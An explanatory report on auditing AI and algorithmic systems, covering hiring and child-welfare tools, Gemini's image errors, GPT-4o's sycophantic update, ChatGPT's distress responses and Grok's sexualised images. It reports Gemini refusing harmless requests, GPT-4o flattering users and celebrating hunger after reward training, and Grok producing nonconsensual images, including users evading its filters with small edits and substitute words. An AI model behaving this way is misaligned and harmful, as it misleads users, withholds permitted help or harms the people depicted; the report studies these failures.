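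People can still sue over disparate impact in employment and housing, because an executive order can't repeal a law. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that it also applies to housing. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* predicted few or no new federal cases but more private lawsuits and state claims. But private plaintiffs may miss the agencies' support. When Judge Lin ruled that the age discrimination law covers job applicants, she relied partly on the EEOC's longstanding interpretation, which the agency could change.

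States can enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did with Earnest less than three months after Trump's order. They can also write new ones. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. General discrimination laws are probably safer from such challenges than AI-specific laws, because they apply to an employer or lender whether a person or a program made the decision.

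## Have failures of chatbots and image generators been measured and corrected?

Companies have stopped some failures quickly by switching off a feature or restoring an older model, but outsiders have rarely measured whether a repair worked. Google paused Gemini's images of people in 2024, and OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of ChatGPT within days in 2025. OpenAI has since reported, based on its own measurements, that ChatGPT responds much better to people in distress. X's restrictions on its chatbot Grok ended the mass production of sexualized images of real people in January 2026, but researchers still found such images in Grok's public posts weeks later. In hiring, the best recent audit found that newer language models no longer favor white applicants and many slightly favor Black ones.

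### Why general-purpose models are harder to audit

COMPAS gives every defendant a score, so an auditor can count how many people in each group it wrongly flags. Chatbots are harder to audit because they write a new answer each time, and someone must first decide what counts as a mistake. Auditors also have no fixed set of applicants to compare. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* counted 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, "across every culture and context", and most of them have no reason to state their race.

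The model may also change before an audit is finished. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in about a year. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, point out that auditors traditionally write matched résumés by hand, which takes too long to repeat every time a company retrains its software. (Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.)

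Answers also vary with the wording of a question, so a gap between groups may come partly from how the auditor worded the prompt. Real conversations avoid this problem, but companies hold most of them and the most serious cases are rare. Constructed prompts let anyone test rare cases, but the measured error rate depends on which prompts the tester wrote.

### Gemini's misplaced diversity

Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to create images of people in February 2024, about three weeks after introducing it. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people. Someone who asks for a picture of football players, for example, probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. But Gemini also varied ethnicity where this made no sense. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery*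 (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said Gemini had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Users had complained that it seemed to refuse to show white people, and Raghavan said Google had not wanted this.

Gemini might well have passed an audit that requested pictures of doctors or football players and measured how varied the people in them were. To find the fault, testers also needed to request pictures in which a varied group would be wrong.

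Pausing Gemini's generation of images of people stopped all the harmless images as well as the wrong ones. Google promised to do "extensive testing" before turning the feature back on, but didn't say in its explanation how often Gemini had made these mistakes. Without that baseline, outsiders can't tell how much a later version improved.

### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic, or too eager to please. It praised users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT responded with lines celebrating hunger.

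OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail what caused the sycophancy. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds of answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

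Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main signal counts, training favors the honest answer. If user ratings make up 40% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favors the flattering one.

The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve updates measured sycophancy, and the user trial was poorly suited to catching it because people often like flattery. Users' approval was a poor measure of what was good for them, much as cost was a poor measure of illness in the hospital software.

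OpenAI finished launching the update on a Friday. By Sunday it was clear that the model was sycophantic, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This removed any sycophancy the update had added, but the older model may have been sycophantic too, since OpenAI had been discussing that risk for some time. The company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat concerns about behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the model. Its account doesn't include measurements of sycophancy before or after the withdrawal.

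### ChatGPT and people in distress

OpenAI did publish figures for a more serious problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people. The company updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, in October 2025 with help from more than 170 clinicians, and reported these results:

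| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in undesired responses in real use (OpenAI's estimate) | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
| Fall in undesired responses to difficult conversations (clinicians' ratings) | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired responses in difficult automated tests, before and after | 27%, then 92% | 77%, then 91% | 50%, then 97% |

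The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two rows use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians belonged to OpenAI's own network and agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time on whether a response was desirable.

The automated results are the weakest evidence, although they look the most impressive. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the answers and that the company built the tests around cases its existing models handled badly. If a developer collects questions that an old model got wrong, almost any other model will do better on them. In the test for psychosis and mania, undesired responses fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with a fall of 65% in real use.

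The estimates from real use are more informative, but they depend on OpenAI's ability to find rare conversations and on its own definition of a good response. OpenAI also didn't publish how often ChatGPT had responded badly in real use, so outsiders can't calculate how many people still get bad responses. None of the figures measure whether users were safer afterwards.

Long conversations have been a particular weakness for chatbots. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards to keep them reliable in long conversations. It also admitted that its filters sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were and failed to block the reply. In October 2025 it reported over 95% reliability on a set of difficult long conversations.

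OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) then reported in May that safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm had improved by another 50%. A score above 95% can't rise by half, so the second test must have been different and probably harder. ChatGPT can now also keep short notes about serious warning signs from earlier conversations, which improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations. Both gains come from OpenAI's internal tests on constructed conversations, and the company didn't publish the underlying scores.

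### Grok and the sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, has a public account on X. Users can reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to change it, and the result appears in the same thread. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in photos or put them in bikinis. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

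The New York Times estimated that at least 41% of these images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65%, or about three million, sexualised women, men or children, counting any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexual. It found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000 images, which implies more than 23,000 in total. Both organisations based their estimates on real public posts.

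On January 8, X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week X said it would block requests to show real people in revealing clothing. After that, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's own app or website.

### Did the restrictions hold?

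Reuters tested Grok after X announced the second set of restrictions. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, nine reporters uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January, a drop that could be due to chance. In many cases the reporters had told Grok that the person was vulnerable or did not consent. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, which shows that a mainstream chatbot can block them.

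These were constructed prompts, and Grok's public account was no longer producing images on the same scale. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) measured what the account still did in real use in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. From February 19 to March 27, they collected a roughly random sample of two million public conversations with Grok, about 50,000 of which contained an image it had made. Using a language model and human checks, they found that about 3% of the conversations with images, or 1,500, produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent. Most targets were women, and nearly a quarter were private individuals.

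The January estimates of 41% and 65% are not directly comparable with the later 3%, because they counted sexualised images in general, while the later study counted only explicit requests to sexualise a real person that Grok had fulfilled. The later count also excludes anything X had already deleted and everything people made in private. But together with the sharp fall in the number of images, it suggests that the restrictions greatly reduced the public abuse without stopping it. The rate did not appear to be falling to zero during the five weeks of the study.

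One reason is that users could ask for a series of small changes, such as a tighter outfit or a different pose, instead of asking for nudity. Fontana and colleagues also cite Lefkowitz's audit of 43 incidents, which found that users had invented substitute words to get past the safeguards. Grok's private services were another gap. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that a think tank analysed user-made Grok content in mid-January and found that most of it showed nudity or sexual activity, though such content does not always involve a real person. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an investigation found explicit material still on the Grok platform in June.

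People shown in nonconsensual sexual images have had little help. In a 2024 experiment cited by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported such images to X. The platform removed none of them within three weeks when the complaint was about consent, but acted quickly when it was about copyright.

### What regulators did about Grok

Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, then lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California's attorney general ordered the company to stop generating such images. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation on January 12, but soon decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The regulator could still investigate X, and planned its own test of Grok on X for February and March.

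Ofcom's page on the case, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), includes no results from that test. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, after X fixed a flaw that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. That flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has not yet decided whether X broke the law. If it finds that X did, it could fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

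The European Commission's investigation, which began on January 26, was also unfinished in early December. EU law requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three reports, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item" in one of them. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help more than enforcing the old ones. Research by Cuevas and Ribeiro, cited by Fontana and colleagues, gives some support to this doubt. It found that a new US rule had not suppressed activity on three forums where people make such images.

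Outside checks remain difficult. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked the campaign group AlgorithmWatch's research on the problem. Fontana and colleagues had to use ten accounts created for their study.

### Do language models favor some job applicants?

Employers can now ask a general-purpose model to read résumés instead of buying a tool trained for that task. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, the researchers wrote four pairs of invented applicants. The two applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black name. Each model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

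The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, gave both applicants the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so white applicants had a 2.12-point advantage. No later model significantly favored white applicants. The table gives the results for five of the models, including a similar test by sex:

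| Model | Advantage by race | Advantage by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | White, 2.12 points | Men, 1.92 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | None detected | Women, 5.80 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Black, 1.04 points | Women, 2.12 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | Black, 0.67 points | Women, 0.18 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | None detected | None detected |

The largest advantage for Black applicants was 3.01 percentage points, in a small model from Meta. A gap of this size matters more when the model accepts fewer applicants. If it accepts 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.94, but if it accepts 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70.

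Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first overcorrected the old bias and then moved the models toward neutrality. The results for OpenAI's models fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't compare the same model before and after this training, and they tested only one model from 2023. They also gave every model the same instructions, so the audit doesn't show whether telling a model to ignore names would help. All the applicants were invented, and nobody knows whether real ones have benefited.

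### Why hiring audits disagree

Other studies have found that language models favor white applicants, favor women, or favor no group. These results differ partly because the studies tested different models and partly because they used different methods. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews two studies that show the effect of method. Tonneau and colleagues ran 14.8 million prompts and found that the size and even the direction of the bias could change depending on how a prompt signalled the same group, such as by a name or a dialect. Vohra and Ravikiran varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons found a reliable difference between groups, but switching from rating applicants to ranking them changed the results about as much as changing the demographic group did.

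Ranking can turn a tiny preference into a decisive one. Suppose a model scores two résumés 8.1 and 8.0, and they differ only in the applicant's name. If the employer interviews everyone above 7, both applicants get an interview. If the employer interviews only the top-ranked applicant, the one with the favored name gets the interview every time. Gao and colleagues tested yes-or-no decisions, so the small gaps they found may not hold when an employer asks a model to rank applicants.

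Whether an audit finds bias for or against women can also depend on the outcome it measures. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models were up to three times more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but recommended paying the women less.

The wording of a job advertisement can affect which candidates a model favors. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favored non-white candidates when the advertisement used inclusive language, and that some penalized them when it used phrases associated with "cultural fit". The study recommends checking advertisements for such wording, which an employer can do without access to the model's training.

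## What makes an organisation act on what an audit finds?

Human review has kept racial gaps smaller in some places and widened them in others, so it is not a dependable safeguard by itself. Organisations seem more likely to act on an audit when someone can stop a launch, when auditors can get the data they need and publish what they find, and when deployers can see a vendor's test results. The evidence for this comes mostly from single cases and interviews, and nobody seems to have tested these conditions by comparing similar organisations.

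### How call workers used a risk score in Allegheny County

Organisations often respond to a critical audit by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When researchers found racial bias in the hospital software, its developer replied that the score was "just one of many data elements" for choosing patients (Albright 2025, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*). The Home Office made a similar argument about police face searches.

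The best-studied example of human review involves the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the Pennsylvania county around Pittsburgh introduced in August 2016. The tool helps county staff decide which families to investigate when they receive reports about children who may be at risk. Staff use it mostly for reports of neglect, because state law requires an investigation whenever someone alleges abuse.

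*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes the first version. One model predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate. Another predicted whether the child would enter foster care within two years if the county did investigate. Each model gave every child a score from 1 to 20, and staff saw only the highest score in the family. If one child scored 1 and 15 and a sibling scored 10 and 3, the screen showed 15.

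A call worker gathered information and made a recommendation before running the tool, and a supervisor then made the final decision. If a child's foster-care score was 18 or higher, the county had to investigate unless the supervisor recorded a reason not to. Supervisors made this exception for 21.0% of these children.

To find out what difference staff made, the researchers compared their decisions with an imaginary policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They first reported that staff had cut the racial gap from 20 percentage points to 9. The county then sent them better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, gave these corrected shares of children investigated:

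| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (imaginary policy) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Staff kept the tool from widening the gap, but the gap was hardly smaller than before the county had a tool. The comparison makes staff look slightly better than it should, because the imaginary policy would have investigated about 59% of these children and staff investigated 47%. But a stricter cut-off would still have left a gap of nearly 12 points. If the county had investigated only children with foster-care scores of 18 or more, it would have investigated 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children.

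Staff seem to have reduced racial disparities by focusing on the current allegation, while the tool relied heavily on a family's past. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said that a prison term ten years earlier "has nothing to do with what's going on today".

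Staff could also recognise some bad scores. For more than a year, a technical fault made the tool show wrong scores for some families. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong.

### Did the tool narrow the gap?

The tool's defenders think this comparison is the wrong one, because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) call it "purely theoretical" and instead compare 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019, before and after the tool was introduced. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap was 3.3 points smaller.

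Most of the change came from families with the highest scores, whom the county investigates by default. The racial gap in this group fell by 6.0 points, or about two thirds, and the reduction lasted. Across all families, the gap fell sharply at first and then grew again. The racial gap in how often children were removed from home within three months also roughly halved, although the statistical evidence for this is weaker.

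The county also seems to have made fewer mistakes. The share of reports that staff dismissed but that ended with a child in foster care within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Investigations that confirmed no allegation fell by 18% for both groups.

This study found a larger improvement than the corrected figures of Stapleton and colleagues, in which the gap shrank by only 0.7 points, and the reason is unclear. The newer study covers more years and counts reports instead of children, which may explain some of the difference. Two of its three authors also helped write the 2017 report on the tool's development, so they have a stake in the tool's reputation.

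The default narrowed the gap at least partly by making the county investigate more high-risk white families. This is levelling down if an investigation mainly burdens a family, but an improvement if it protects a child whom staff would otherwise have missed.

An outside audit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) raises another objection, which neither comparison answers. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* argues that choices in a tool's design can amount to policy decisions. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* (2023), some of the tool's predictors mark families permanently, so they are "forever seen as riskier to their children". The family has no way to make the tool disregard an old record, as a sympathetic worker could.

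### Trials of similar tools

The strongest evidence that a score can help staff comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in another US county. Teams of social workers had access to a similar score for some families but not others, with a total sample of 4,681. Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated the same share of families overall. Teams with the score also investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, without a detectable rise in harm. But Black children made up only 4% of the sample, so that result is much less certain than the one for injuries.

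The teams' notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. They did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores, and the researchers estimate that the tool would have done worse on its own. Their trial is part of a research program led by Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, but hospital records are a good outcome measure because neither the social workers nor the tool's designers create them.

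Staff may also ignore a score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado, where some teams could see a score. They found only two cases in which staff changed their decision because of a high score. Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and explained away scores they disagreed with. This independence protects families from inaccurate scores but also limits the benefit of accurate ones.

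### When judges widened the gap

In Kentucky, human discretion had the opposite effect. Judges could already see a score for the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. From June 2011, the state also recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made judges 30–40% more likely to waive money bail in borderline cases, perhaps because they would be blamed less if a released defendant committed another crime.

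Judges still often ignored the recommendation. American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, when full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Albright found that judges also departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. According to Cheng and colleagues, an earlier version of Albright's research suggested that the racial gap in bail decisions grew after the recommendations were introduced, and was larger than it would have been if judges had followed them.

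A gap can grow in this way even if both groups benefit. Suppose judges release 50 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 Black defendants with the same low score. After the state recommends release for all of them, judges release 70 of the white defendants and 60 of the Black ones, which opens a gap of 10 percentage points between people the tool rated the same.

Research on sentencing has found a similar problem. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, in which judges who used risk scores gave markedly less jail time but also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, estimate that although strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment, it would have lengthened sentences for young people.

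The results probably differed partly because the tools recommended different things. In Allegheny, a high score recommended intruding on a family, and staff could decide against it if the current allegation seemed minor. Kentucky's tool recommended leniency, which judges could withhold from people they distrusted. Allegheny also had two people consider each report and required supervisors to explain any exceptions they made for the highest scores. Grimon and Mills found that their tool improved equity more in larger teams, which suggests that having to discuss a decision may help. But no study has varied these features one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most.

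### Who can stop a launch?

An organisation can also run an internal audit before launch, while developers can still change the system. The best-known plan for such an audit is *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Google staff. The auditors establish what a product is for and whom it could harm, identify the people responsible for it, collect documents from the developers, test the system, and weigh the remaining risks. The paper illustrates the method with hypothetical products, so it is not evidence that such audits prevent harm.

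Interviews suggest that staff who find a problem often can't get anyone to act on it. For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations. The interviewees described unclear accountability and employers that responded mainly to outside pressure. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues found that ethics staff struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and took personal risks when they raised concerns.

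The cases in this report also suggest that it matters who has the authority to act. Amsterdam stopped its welfare model because the responsible official had the power to do so and the city had decided beforehand what the pilot needed to show. OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT but could not block it. A repair may not last if the people who made it can undo it, as UK police chiefs did when they lowered their face-search threshold again.

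Staff who raise concerns can also lose their positions. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's ethical AI team and helped write the internal audit framework. Gebru left the company in December 2020 and Mitchell in February 2021. Google said that Gebru had resigned, which she disputes, and that it had dismissed Mitchell for breaking its rules. Other companies have cut whole teams. Twitter cut its ethics team in 2022. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate office that sets its responsible AI policies. Meta broke up its Responsible AI team later that year and moved most of its members to generative AI. OpenAI disbanded its team on the long-term control of AI in 2024 and its mission alignment team in February 2026.

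Companies generally presented the later changes as reorganisations, and moving specialists into product teams could give them more influence. Nobody seems to have measured whether harmful launches became more common afterwards, but a team is in a weak position to overrule executives who can dissolve it.

### Why access to data is not enough

The Allegheny research shows how much an auditor depends on the organisation's help. The county had shared its data before the first study, and in April 2022 its staff warned the researchers that they had used unsuitable files and that some children had more than one identification number. Correcting the data reduced it from 51,750 records to 35,697. The share of children whom the county investigated had appeared to rise by about 10 percentage points after it introduced the tool, but the corrected data showed no noticeable rise.

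The correction also undid a finding about accuracy. At first, the tool alone seemed to be right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues could no longer say which was more accurate. Their main finding about race still held, but an auditor who had never heard from the county would have unknowingly published the other errors.

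Auditors also need records of how developers built a system, and these are often missing. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as slow and optional, especially when they work on several projects at once. Without these records, auditors may not be able to check where the training data came from or who labelled it.

Companies usually justify limits on access by citing trade secrets, users' privacy, security, or the risk that people will learn to game the system. They may also fear that access will give someone evidence to sue them. Privacy is often the easiest of these concerns to address. The Allegheny researchers worked with anonymised records in a secure location, and Amsterdam ran journalists' tests on its own computers and gave them only the totals. The fear of lawsuits, which may also keep New York employers from publishing their audits, is harder to overcome.

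### Who pays, and who can publish?

An auditor's independence may affect which questions it asks as much as how honestly it answers them. Allegheny County also commissioned an evaluation of its tool from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince, researchers at Stanford, who reported in 2019. The four main evaluations of the tool approached it differently:

| Evaluators | Connection to the tool | What they examined | Main finding on fairness |
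|---|---|---|---|
| Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince | Commissioned by the county | Decisions before and after the tool | Smaller racial gap in investigations, possibly a larger one in accuracy |
| Stapleton and colleagues | University researchers with county data | Tool alone and staff with the tool | Much larger gap with the tool alone |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Two of the three helped develop the tool | Decisions before and after the tool | Smaller gap in investigations and removals |
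| ACLU and HRDAG | Outside critics | The tool's design | Some families marked permanently |

These findings can all be true. A county that read only the evaluations by people it had hired or worked with would learn that its decisions had probably become more equal, but might not learn how unequal they would be if staff began to defer to the score. An evaluation can be useful even when the organisation pays for it, but an organisation that chooses all its auditors can avoid some questions.

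The right to publish also matters because it lets outsiders learn what an audit found. Some employers in New York paid for bias audits and then kept bad results to themselves. By giving up its right to block publication, pymetrics let outsiders learn about problems in its models. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, surveyed 152 people who carry out AI audits or do related work, and recommended that the law require independent audits and the disclosure of their main findings. Some evidence supports disclosure, since the companies named in *Gender Shades* improved their products within months. The paper's other proposals, such as accrediting auditors, remain largely untested.

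### Can deployers see the vendor's tests?

A deployer can hardly act on problems that its vendor keeps secret. Barcelona's employment agency, for example, could not find out how its recruitment platform matched candidates to jobs. Cheng and colleagues report that child welfare agencies in Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped privately developed risk tools after brief trials because the tools had high error rates and the agencies could not see how they worked. Los Angeles County later began working with the team behind Allegheny's tool, whose methods and predictors are public.

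An agency finds it harder to leave a vendor once it relies on that vendor for its data or daily work. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, recommend that public contracts guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing, and that they let an agency switch vendors without losing essential data. This advice is sensible because an agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, but the article offers no evidence that such clauses have reduced harm.

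Agencies also have to know which systems they use. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller found that New York City had "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI, after examining agencies that included the police and the child welfare service. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports on the Comptroller's follow-up audit, which found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the recommendations. It had defined AI, formed a steering committee and begun assessing risks, but it still had no complete inventory of its tools. It relied on agencies to report their own systems, many risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns.

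City officials replied that their latest annual report listed a record number of tools. In 2025, before the Comptroller's follow-up, the City Council had passed laws requiring the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess the risks of city systems and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By late summer the city had budgeted for six positions but announced nothing about the office's work.
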